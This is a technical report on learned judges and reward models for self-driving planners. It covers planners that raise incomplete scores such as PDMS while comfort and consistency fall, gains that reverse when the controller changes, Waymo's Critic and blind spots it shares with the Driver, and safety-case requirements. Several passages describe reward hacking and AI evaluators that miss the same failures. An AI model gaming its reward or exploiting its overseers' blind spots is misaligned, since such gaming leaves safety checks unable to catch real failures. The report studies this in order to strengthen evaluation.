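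NoRD improved on all three measures, so optimising for an incomplete score doesn't always damage what the score omits. It started from a much lower score and had more obvious mistakes to fix. The share of its trajectories that passed the collision and drivable-area checks rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Its progress score also rose, but only because fewer trajectories had their progress set to zero for failing either check. Among trajectories that passed, progress hardly changed (0.846 to 0.847). NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of human-derived trajectories, which may have prevented strange solutions, but nobody has tested this.

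On NAVSIM v2's two-stage test, reinforcement learning did not detectably improve EPDMS, a broader score, for Qwen-Drive or either version of ReCogDrive, while NoRD gained 0.079. Qwen-Drive and ReCogDrive stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but their plans became much less consistent from one to the next. ReCogDrive-8B's extended comfort, which measures this consistency, fell from 0.769 to 0.204 in the original scenes.

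Thresholds hid other changes. Only 0.14% of the NAVSIM trajectories failed the comfort check, so planners could drive much less smoothly before losing points. In 274 of 450 scenes, multiple candidates out of DiffusionDrive v2's 800 tied for the highest PDMS, typically about 147 of them. Some of the tied trajectories were nearly straight, while others wobbled from side to side.

In a separate test on nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of a planner called Plan-R1 from 0.855 to 0.889. Its average peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose by 18%, but its comfort score stayed near 1. The new average peak, 0.90 m/s³, was still gentle, so this example shows that the score can fail to reflect a change in comfort, but not that passengers would have minded.

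### Gains that depend on how the car follows its plan

NAVSIM scores the motion of a simulated car that tries to follow the plan. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² because the controller smoothed out much of the change. Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans before scoring them, which removed at least 70% of the wobble in heading but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01.

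A real car also has a controller, and Zhu and colleagues don't regard smoothing as a fault in itself. To test whether the gains depended on smoothing, they ran planners in the simulator WorldEngine on 288 difficult four-second scenes, with a new plan every half-second. In one setting, a controller tracked the plan. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly to the planned position and took on the planned speed. The table shows how much optimisation changed PDMS in each setting. It includes TOAD, which searches for a high-scoring trajectory as the car drives and leaves the planner's weights unchanged.

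| Planner | Change with a controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Reinforcement learning improved the first three planners in one setting and made them much worse in the other. It cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with a controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback.

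The problem came from repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues executed a single fixed plan from Qwen-Drive, switching between the two settings changed its score by only 0.005. But in an earlier set of playback runs, the trained planner kept planning to slow down and then replacing that plan with a faster one. Suppose one plan has the car at 7 m/s after half a second and 6.5 m/s after a full second. Half a second later, the next plan sets a speed of 8.7 m/s for the moment when the first plan had 6.5 m/s. Each plan looks cautious on its own, yet the car accelerates. Of the trained planner's plans, 83% included a slowdown of this kind, but in 196 of 287 scenes every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment. Before reinforcement learning, that happened in only one scene. In one case, the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

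The reversals show that a gain measured with one controller may not hold with another, which matters to a company that puts the same planner in several vehicles. They don't show that these planners would crash in real cars, because the scenes were short, had traffic that didn't react, and were selected from another planner's failures. Playback is also less realistic than a controller, since no car can follow its plan perfectly.

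### Learned judges as training targets

A learned judge could penalise wrong-way driving without a written rule against it, but one that learns to predict a rule-based score will inherit that score's omissions. TOAD relies on such a judge, a network that predicts PDMS. In Zhu and colleagues' test, one round of search raised the official PDMS of the trajectory with the highest predicted score by 0.008, but the driving-direction score fell from 0.94 to 0.91 and EPDMS fell from 0.809 to 0.795. Driving direction got worse because PDMS ignores it, not because the network overestimated PDMS.

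TOAD favours trajectories with high predicted scores, but it also penalises discomfort and departures from the original plan. With these penalties, its direction score fell less. Another version, whose target included direction, improved slightly on that measure.

DriveJudge, which has no traffic-light rule, would have a similar gap if developers trained a planner with it.

Other projects have trained planners with learned rewards. *IRL-VLA* (2025) fine-tunes a driving model with rewards from what it calls a reward world model. In *Gen-Drive*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on pairs of possible futures for the same scene. They first filtered out obvious failures such as collisions, then had GPT-4o choose the better future where simple measurements couldn't. They report that planners using this reward outperformed planners using hand-designed rewards on nuPlan's closed-loop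 test. This is useful evidence because nuPlan's score is separate from the learned reward, though that score is itself a set of hand-written rules.

The DriveReward experiment found the opposite. Chen and colleagues trained a planner that did better on Bench2Drive with a rule-based reward than with their learned one. The learned reward still raised the planner's score from 40.2 to 51.4, but it imitated the rule-based score, so it isn't surprising that the rule-based reward worked better.

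Comfort fell from 42.9 to 19.2 with the learned reward and to 14.8 with rules. This could be a side effect of optimisation, but Bench2Drive's comfort score is higher when a car stands still, so the drop may only mean that the cars spent less time stuck. Neither *Gen-Drive* nor DriveReward tested whether people preferred the resulting driving.

### Poutine and AutoVLA

The planners Poutine and AutoVLA are sometimes treated as a test case for training on human ratings. Both build on Qwen2.5 models and use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. As in DriveCritic's training, this makes above-average outputs more likely. Poutine's reward was the Rater Feedback Score, while AutoVLA's was displacement error. On Waymo's hidden test set, Poutine had a Rater Feedback Score of 7.99 and AutoVLA 7.56. Xu and colleagues write that Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning, mainly because its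 reward matched the test.

That may be true, but it explains little of the difference between the two planners' scores. Rowe and colleagues also submitted the version of Poutine from before reinforcement learning on human ratings, and it scored 7.91. The ratings therefore added only about 0.08 of Poutine's 0.43 lead over AutoVLA.

The planners had different training data and different written explanations of the driving. AutoVLA was trained on Waymo's dataset, nuPlan and nuScenes, while Poutine combined Waymo's data with 83 hours of driving in Japan. Before reinforcement learning, leaving out the Japanese data lowered Poutine's validation score from 8.12 to 7.95, a bigger effect than training on the reward had on the test set. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its planner had the leaderboard's top score in "Spotlight", the category of hardest scenes, on 22 May 2025,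 although Poutine may not have been on the leaderboard by then.

A fair comparison would train the same starting model twice, once with each reward. It would also need a separate measure of driving quality, since a planner trained on the Rater Feedback Score has an advantage when judged by that score. In one experiment, Rowe and colleagues held back 63 of the 479 rated scenes from training, and the score improved on those too. This shows that Poutine hadn't just memorised the training scenes, though it could still have learned the score's faults.

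Those faults affect training directly. The score never falls below 4, so if all eight trajectories Poutine generates for a scene are far from the rated ones, they all get 4. GRPO then has no above-average trajectory to reinforce, even if one stops safely and another hits a pedestrian. Poutine's reward is also computed from human ratings by a fixed formula, so its results are only weak evidence about training against a learned judge.

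### A planner that criticises its own plan

In most of these systems, the judge is separate from the planner. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Judge, Then Drive*, used one vision-language model for both jobs in a system called CriticVLA. The model first produces a rough trajectory, then writes a critique of it, marking six risks as true or false: collision, speed, direction, pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. The critique also suggests a change, such as slowing from 1.4 m/s to a stop, and the model uses it to produce the final trajectory.

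The critic was trained on 12.9 million trajectories. About 2 million were the model's own rough plans, and the rest were recorded drives that the researchers had deliberately made worse, for example by changing the speed, shifting the car sideways or making it collide with something. Software labelled the risks by comparing each trajectory with an expert's route and checking for collisions and broken traffic rules, so the critic learned from automated checks rather than human opinions.

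Yang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the quality Q of the final trajectory A₁:

Q(A₁) ≥ β·Q* + (1 − β)·Q(A₀) − ρ·L_Q·(1 − β + L_C)

A₀ is the rough trajectory, Q* is the best achievable quality, and β is the share of the gap between A₀'s quality and Q* that the critic can close on its training examples. The distance from A₀ to the nearest training example is ρ, and the two L terms limit how sharply quality and the critic's corrections can change between similar trajectories. Yang and colleagues estimate β at about 0.1. If the rough trajectory has a quality of 80 and the best possible is 100, the guaranteed quality after correction is at least 82 for a familiar trajectory. For an unfamiliar one, the last term lowers the guarantee, possibly to below 80. This is also the main danger in training against a learned judge, because optimisation can lead the planner to trajectories unlike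 the judge's training examples.

CriticVLA scored 88.0 on Bench2Drive and completed 73.3% of routes successfully, compared with 85.1 and 67.3% for SimLingo, the best earlier planner in the comparison. The two systems differ in more than the critic, so the critic may not explain the whole improvement. Correcting a plan once also gives the planner less opportunity to exploit the critic's mistakes than a long search would. But a model that misses a cyclist when it plans may miss the same cyclist when it checks the plan, so this kind of self-criticism can improve driving without providing an independent check on it.

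### The missing experiment

No published driving study appears to have collected new human ratings while training a planner harder and harder against a learned judge of human preferences. TOAD comes closest, but its judge predicts a rule-based score. It is therefore unclear how hard a planner can be trained against a learned judge before higher scores stop meaning better driving.

Evidence from other fields suggests that a system trained against a score can raise it without a matching improvement at the real task. *EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes models that generate human movement from text, describes what can happen when training continues for too long. Asked for a person who lifts their right foot and sets it down, the model might show someone lifting the foot continuously, which matches part of the description very well. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)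 trained a model to answer questions about charts with a reward that depended only on the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. That reward was a crude rule, so a good learned judge should do better.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Developers could save copies of a planner at regular points in training, run each copy through the same new scenes, and have people compare the drives without knowing which copy produced them. If the judge's score kept rising after human preference had levelled off, the developers would know roughly when to stop training.

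### Keeping a judge useful after training

The most obvious precaution is to use one judge for training and another for release. The two-stage NAVSIM test shows why this can work, since three planners that had improved on PDMS made no clear gain on it. But the second judge has to make different mistakes. If each judge misses 10% of failures and their mistakes are independent, the release judge will still catch about 90% of the failures the training judge missed. It may catch hardly any of them if both judges learned from the same raters' labels.

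Repeated submissions can also turn a release judge into a target, even if no one trains on it. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing, and developers submit 20 bad versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers should therefore limit how often they consult the release judge and reserve some scenes to use only once.

Human raters who didn't supply the training labels offer a more independent check, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements for this reason. They should review some drives chosen at random and some that the training judge scored very highly, because those high-scoring drives are where the planner is most likely to have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. New scenes labelled by the same raters would be weaker evidence, since the planner may also have learned to exploit those raters' habits.

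Developers can limit how far training moves the planner by penalising departures from its original behaviour, or by stopping training when results on a separate validation set get worse, as *EasyTune* recommends. Neither method is guaranteed to work. Qwen-Drive was rewarded for staying close to human trajectories, and it still lost more than any other planner under playback. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing planners with more than one form of execution and reporting raw measurements, such as peak jerk, alongside the scores.

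The judge also needs to be retested on the newly trained planner, even if the planner has improved. Suppose a judge catches 900 of the 1,000 bad clips in a million, as in the earlier example, and training eliminates exactly those 900. The car then drives badly a tenth as often, but the judge misses all the remaining failures. Its catch rate has fallen from 90% to zero, and it wrongly reports no failures.

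## Waymo's Critic and its reference driver

Waymo's Critic is the best-documented learned judge in commercial use. Waymo uses it to train its automated driving system, the Waymo Driver, and to check whether the training worked. The company also has a very different evaluator, a simulated human whose response to a dangerous situation serves as a standard for the Driver's.

### Large Critics that train small ones

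The Critic is adapted from the Waymo Foundation Model, a large general model that Waymo uses for several tasks. One part of the Foundation Model combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect objects quickly. Another is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that helps with unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the lane is physically clear.

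Waymo adapts the foundation model into three large "Teacher" models: a Driver that plans, a Simulator that creates scenes to drive in, and a Critic that evaluates driving. The Teachers are too big to run in a car or to evaluate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains a smaller "Student" version of each, a method known as distillation. The Critic Teacher produces evaluations that help train the Critic Student, and it also builds evaluation datasets automatically.

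Suppose a Waymo car brakes late for a cyclist. The Critic Student scans the driving log and flags the event. Waymo then generates better ways of handling the situation, such as slowing down earlier, and trains the Driver on them. Waymo tests the updated Driver in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. In a separate loop, the Driver trains in simulation by reinforcement learning, and the Critic helps supply the rewards and penalties.

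The Critic checks for dangerous and illegal driving, as well as jerky turns and uncomfortable braking, so it would need a separate error rate for each. Waymo hasn't published those rates, how well the Critic's verdicts match those of human raters, or how often the raters agree with each other. Waymo writes that the Critic and its driving data let it "precisely measure the Driver's quality in any scenario", but outsiders can't check this without those figures.

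Distillation makes the missing figures more important. If the Teacher catches 95% of failures, and the Student catches 95% of those but none that the Teacher missed, the Student catches about 90% of all failures. Its measured rate would still be 95% in a test that treats the Teacher's verdicts as the correct answers.

### Violations that a school district found

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how outsiders can find failures without the Critic. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the company identified this event through "field monitoring", which may or may not have involved the Critic.

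After a similar incident in Atlanta, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. It found that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 20 times since August 2025, as FOX 7 Austin reports in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers hadn't reported any of these violations.

Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December. Most of the known incidents happened after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

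The later incidents don't prove that the Critic approved a bad fix, because at least one also involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus and sent a remote human agent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

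The Austin videos would make a useful test of the Critic, because the failures they show were found without it. Waymo could run the Critic on its own logs of the 20 violations and publish how many it flags. Even if it flagged all 20, its miss rate for this kind of violation could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit would be higher if the violations had a common cause.

### One foundation model behind the Driver and the Critic

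Waymo argues that without a robust Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But the Driver and the Critic come from the same foundation model, and Waymo uses that model's description of the scene, including objects and road layout, for both driving and evaluation. If the model doesn't recognise that a row of cones closes a lane, the Driver may enter the lane and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo's recall filing listed failure to recognise a construction zone as one of two possible causes of the freeway incidents in May.

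Suppose the Driver makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 clips, and the Critic normally misses 5% of errors but misses half of those that share a cause with its own mistakes. At 4 million miles a week and 20 mph, Waymo's cars would produce about 36 million 20-second clips a week. The table shows how many errors would get past the Critic.

| Share of the Driver's errors with a shared cause | Errors the Critic misses | Clips with a missed error | Missed errors per week |
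|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1,800 |
| 20% | 14% | 1 in 7,100 | 5,000 |
| 50% | 27.5% | 1 in 3,600 | 9,900 |
| All | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 18,000 |

In the worst case, ten times as many errors get through as the normal miss rate implies. Developers can avoid this underestimate by measuring the miss rate on a representative sample of the current Driver's errors, because that measurement includes the effect of the shared blind spots.

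No published study measures how often a driving system and its judge make the same mistakes, but there is good evidence from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points, and a shared architecture about 8. On a separate leaderboard, two Llama models, one apparently derived from the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Waymo's Driver and Critic are also closely related, though training them for different tasks may have made their mistakes less alike.

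A judge can also be too generous to a model related to it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly reports that judges favour models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase.

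An obvious remedy is to build the Critic from an unrelated model, but this may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two evaluators both accept something false:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In one of their tests on 15 language models, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, two driving judges that each missed 10% of failures would both miss 4.2% of failures if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. But if the judge from the other family missed 15% instead of 10%, both would miss 4.3%, and using a different family would no longer help.

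The models' actual results showed the same pattern. With one method of reading the models' internal states, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a second evaluator.

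### Checks outside the Critic

The Critic and the Driver can reach different verdicts even though they share a foundation model, because the Driver has to act before it knows what will happen, while the Critic can review the whole log. If a cyclist is hidden behind a van when the car starts to turn, the Critic can use the later frames in which the cyclist appears. Later frames don't help if the model fails to recognise something even in plain view.

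Waymo also has a separate validation layer in the car that checks every planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". A collision check can stop the car from driving into a detected obstacle even if both the Driver and the Critic would accept the plan. However, Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, and the foundation model produces some of the signals it uses, so its checks may be independent while its information about the scene is not. The checks also miss some violations, such as those involving school buses.

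Crashes and complaints are evidence that doesn't depend on the foundation model. Waymo uses feedback from riders and communities, alongside the Critic, to find driving that needs improvement. This feedback is slow and incomplete, as the Austin bus drivers' silence shows, but a passenger or a bus camera is unlikely to miss the same problems as the Driver.

### A human driver who never looks away

Waymo's reference models have a narrower purpose than the Critic. They estimate how well a good human driver would have avoided a given collision. The earlier model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), estimates when an attentive driver would start to react to a threat and what evasive action they would take. Waymo (2022) used it to help assess the Driver before removing the human from the driver's seat in Phoenix and San Francisco, and then to evaluate new software.

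*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested the Waymo Driver and NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo Driver prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The Waymo Driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and had the lower risk in every conflict. NIEON is a demanding benchmark because no real person is always attentive, but 16 conflicts are too few to show how large the Waymo Driver's advantage is in general.

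NIEON also starts each conflict in the position and at the speed the automated car had chosen, so it can't show that a careful human would have slowed down earlier. This became important after a Waymo car hit a child who had come out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and in the company's "peer-reviewed model" a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the modelled human driver.

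Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this comparison leaves out caution before the child became visible. It was school drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Assuming steady braking, a car that started about 1 mph slower and braked over the same distance would have stopped just before the point of contact. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

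### How ReD works

In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a more complete model that it developed with TU Delft in the Netherlands. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also simulates how the person chooses between braking and swerving, and how they change the plan as the situation develops.

ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what happens close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects to make progress, stay in lane and avoid crashing. When an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, events no longer match those expectations, and the driver looks for an action that would bring them back in line.

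Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, turn this into a simulation that repeats the following steps:

1. The simulated driver estimates the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead from how large it looks and how quickly it appears to grow. It can't detect very slow growth.
2. It imagines many possible movements of the other vehicle, and treats legal and normal ones as more likely unless the vehicle is already behaving badly.
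3. It measures how badly its current plan fits its preferences, and adds up this "surprise" over time.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best one it finds.

In one simulation, the driver follows another car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a gap of 1.5 seconds. When the car ahead brakes hard, the driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise for a new plan. Moving a foot to the brake takes 0.2 seconds more, so the driver's car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds, when it has travelled 21 m.

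### How well ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third without changing them.

| Conflict | Human data | Used to adjust the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | Earlier simulator and road studies | Yes | Braking times and strength followed the human trends |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | 21–22 people per variant, UK simulator | Yes | Similar escape routes and crashes, but steering was late in one variant |
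| Car turns right into the driver's path | 26 people per variant, Canadian simulator | No | Similar crashes, with median reaction times generally within 0.2 seconds |

The third result is the strongest, because the model couldn't have been adjusted to fit it. The model also reproduced human failures. In one variant of the second conflict, where the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of simulations. Schumann and colleagues also tested a machine-learned traffic model on this conflict, but it matched people poorly, probably in part because its training data had too few dangerous situations.

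Waymo uses ReD as a standard for a careful and competent driver, which is different from matching ordinary people. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate in that variant fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. An automated car that crashed 70% of the time would do better than the first version and worse than the second. Someone still has to decide how much planning ability to expect of a competent driver, because data on typical drivers can't determine that.

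### What ReD can and cannot judge

ReD can measure how well a car avoids a collision, but not whether its driving is courteous or legal. If a car passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody, there is no collision for ReD to avoid, so a written rule or a judge like the Critic has to catch the violation. The simulated driver's preference for staying in its lane guides only its own actions.

Waymo writes that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, which would address Koopman's objection. The comparisons with human data don't test this, because each begins with another vehicle creating a conflict. They also include no other traffic besides that vehicle, which doesn't react to the driver. Schumann and colleagues note that the model needs further work to represent how people notice sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The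 published tests therefore don't show what a careful human would have done in Santa Monica.

ReD has two advantages over the Critic as an independent check. Its designers built it from explicit theories of human behaviour, so it is less likely to share the foundation model's mistakes, although it still needs an accurate record of the scene. Waymo has also released the research code under a non-commercial licence that permits benchmarking, so other researchers can look for faults in it.

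### What other developers have published

Nvidia (with DriveJudge) and Wayve (with Lingo-Judge) have published more than Waymo about how well their learned judges agree with people, but neither company's results show how well its evaluators work on cars in service. Tesla, Zoox and the large Chinese developers don't appear to have published comparable accuracy figures for a learned judge of driving.

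Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that such systems need extra guardrails because even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter standards would favour the company with the most driverless experience. The concern about hallucination also applies to Waymo's own Critic, which is an AI model.

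Outsiders can sometimes judge a system by its results instead. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and cut its rates by 50% for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. The cut shows that Lemonade expected fewer or cheaper claims, but it doesn't show whether Tesla's internal evaluators catch bad driving.

In January 2026, a Zoox robotaxi hit the opening door of a parked car, and Zoox described the collision as "unavoidable". Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open and slowed down or moved over. A reference driver that could anticipate such risks might help answer that question, but Koopman writes that Zoox isn't releasing the video.

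## What a safety review would need before relying on a learned judge

A judge may be good enough to pick out clips for engineers to watch but too unreliable to support a software release. A reviewer should ask for more evidence when a false pass would do more harm. The table lists five uses, starting with the one where a false pass would do the least harm. The evidence listed for each use is a reasonable minimum, not a legal requirement.

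| Use of the judge | Result of a false pass | Evidence that would suffice | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting clips for people to view | A bad clip goes unwatched | Flagged clips contain many more failures than random ones | The engineers who watch the clips |
| Choosing regression tests | Later versions can repeat a fault that nobody tests for | Catch rate for each kind of failure, using failures found without the judge | The test team |
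| Comparing software versions | The worse version may win | Error rates measured separately on each version's driving | A team that doesn't train the planner |
| Supplying evidence for release | A safety claim leaves out failures that nobody saw | Limits on the miss rate for this release, fresh human labels and stability tests | An outside assessor with access to the clips |
| Deciding release alone | Unsafe software reaches the road without another check | None | Nobody |

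The judge in the earlier example of a million clips is good enough for sorting, even though it misses 10% of failures. Engineers lose little if they also follow up on complaints and watch some of the clips it passed.

A judge's overall catch rate doesn't show whether it misses every failure of one kind. Suppose a judge catches 95% of all failures but none that involve school buses. Engineers who use it to sort clips will miss a few bad ones. If a team uses it to build a regression suite, which replays old scenes after a software change to check that fixed faults haven't returned, the suite will have no school-bus scenes. A version that drives past school buses illegally can then still pass every test.

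More labels wouldn't justify letting a judge decide on a release by itself, because some of the necessary evidence can't come from driving clips. A judge can't show that the backup computer works, or that the tests covered the roads the cars will use. One of the Waymo cars that passed a school bus in Austin did so after a remote human agent gave it a wrong answer, and tests of the driving software alone would not have predicted that error.

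### How a safety case would cite a judge

A safety case divides a large claim, such as the absence of unreasonable risk, into smaller ones that evidence can support. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new release drives unreasonably in fewer than 1 in 2,000 clips in one city. The developer records 100,000 clips of 20 seconds, or about 556 hours of driving. The judge flags 1,020 of them. People watch all the flagged clips, which takes less than six hours, and confirm 27 as failures.

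Because people check every flag, false alarms cost time but don't distort the result. Only the judge's misses matter. The count of 27 could be low by chance, and its 95% upper limit is about 37. If c is the share of failures that the judge catches:

upper limit on the failure rate = 37 / (100,000 · c)

| Share of failures the judge catches | Upper limit on the failure rate | Does the claim hold? |
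|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 2,400 | Yes |
| 74% | 1 in 2,000 | Only just |
| 60% | 1 in 1,600 | No |

The safety case therefore has to show that the judge catches at least 74% of failures. The judge's catch rate will also be an estimate, and combining two limits that each have 95% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence in the result.

The claim can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. For example, clips recorded in summer don't include children walking to school in the dark. If the catch rate came from an older version of the planner, or if developers have since trained the planner against the judge, the judge may miss far more than that rate suggests. The people who review its flags may also overlook the same problems as the raters who trained it.

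This claim also gives an awkward lane change the same weight as a near miss with a child. Severe failures need a separate claim, but there may be few examples to support it. If only 3 of the labelled failures were severe and the judge caught all 3, its miss rate for severe failures could still be as high as 63%.

A safety review also needs a baseline for the failure rate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. To get a human baseline, the developer could run the same judge on human drives through the same streets. But people would have to label some of those drives too, because the judge may make different mistakes on human driving.

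### Judges as software tools

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, has a clause on confidence in software tools (part 8, clause 11). It covers test and analysis tools as well as compilers, according to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*. Engineers assess whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the product or hide an existing one, and how likely they are to notice the error.

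As Siemens explains, a tool gets the lower impact rating only if there is an argument that it can't introduce errors or fail to detect them. A learned judge used in safety testing would get the higher rating, since a false pass is a failure to detect an error. Its tool confidence level would then depend on the other checks. It could be at level 1 if other tests would almost certainly catch its misses, and at level 3 if nobody looks at what it accepts. Qualification is mandatory at levels 2 and 3 but not needed at level 1, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*.

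One way to qualify a tool is to show that engineers have used it for the same purpose under similar conditions. This works well for a compiler that has done the same job for years, but poorly for a learned judge whose task changes with each new planner.

The clause also aims to reduce the risk of undetected tool malfunctions, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. But a learned judge can accept a dangerous drive without malfunctioning. ISO 21448 fits this problem more closely because it deals with hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough. Model Engineering Solutions' *Tool Management for Compliance* lists it among the standards that address tool management.

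Machine learning has been an awkward fit for ISO 26262 for years. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how using machine learning affects the standard's safety process and recommended changes to accommodate it. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, but according to ISO it doesn't provide "specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods", and the development of AI outside the vehicle is beyond its scope. Its scope statement mentions that field monitoring by external systems, one of the jobs developers give to learned judges, can affect safety indirectly. Developers may still use the document as a reference where no specific guidance exists.

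The page *ISO/PAS 8800* by Validas, a company that works on tool qualification, describes the tool principles of ISO 26262 as directly applicable under ISO/PAS 8800, including to tools for labelling data and verifying AI systems. Those principles may give a reviewer a process to follow, but they don't establish how many missed failures are acceptable in a tool that is itself a trained model.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers the whole automated driving system (ADS). Its contents include the safety case, examples of validation metrics and an annex on AI, but no section specifically on learned evaluators. It also exempts any system that was in operation or under development before its publication in April 2025, which presumably includes much of the software in today's robotaxis. ISO has marked both this standard and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision,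 according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, and the next editions could address learned evaluators.

### Applying the rules for simulators to judges

The EU's rules on simulation are a better model for validating a judge. They allow manufacturers to use simulation as evidence for approval, but approval can't rest on simulation alone, and the authority must conduct or witness a set of physical tests. Manufacturers also have to show that their simulation tools are credible. Most of those requirements have an obvious equivalent for a learned judge:

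| EU requirement for simulation tools | Equivalent for a learned judge |
|---|---|
| Document the data used for validation and what it covers | Record who labelled which clips, and which software was driving |
| Store every version used to produce certification data | Keep the model's weights, prompt and settings |
| Measure random variation and make exact reruns possible | Report how often verdicts change, and save what is needed to repeat them |
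| Find which inputs affect the results most | Change the wording, the images and the objects in the scene |
| Estimate uncertainty and add safety margins | Use the upper limit on the miss rate instead of the best estimate |
| Let the authority run its own tests | Give the authority clips that the developer has never had |

A judge that developers use through another company's online service may fail several of these requirements. If the provider replaces the model, nobody can rerun the old verdicts, even if the developers stored the model's name.

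How much scrutiny a simulation tool needs depends on how badly people could be hurt and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest. The same approach would work for the five uses of a judge. Technical guidance on assessing simulation tools from the EU's Joint Research Centre would be a practical starting point.

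Engineers can check a simulator's braking distance by measuring a real car's, but the standard for reasonable driving comes from people, who disagree. Unlike a simulator's validation, a learned judge's validation therefore has to include how often its raters agreed and how they settled disputes.

It is also unclear when these rules already apply to a judge. The regulation defines a simulation toolchain as a combination of simulation tools that support the validation of an ADS. A judge that scores simulated drives could count as part of a toolchain. The same judge probably wouldn't count when it scores recordings of real driving, even if its verdicts matter just as much.

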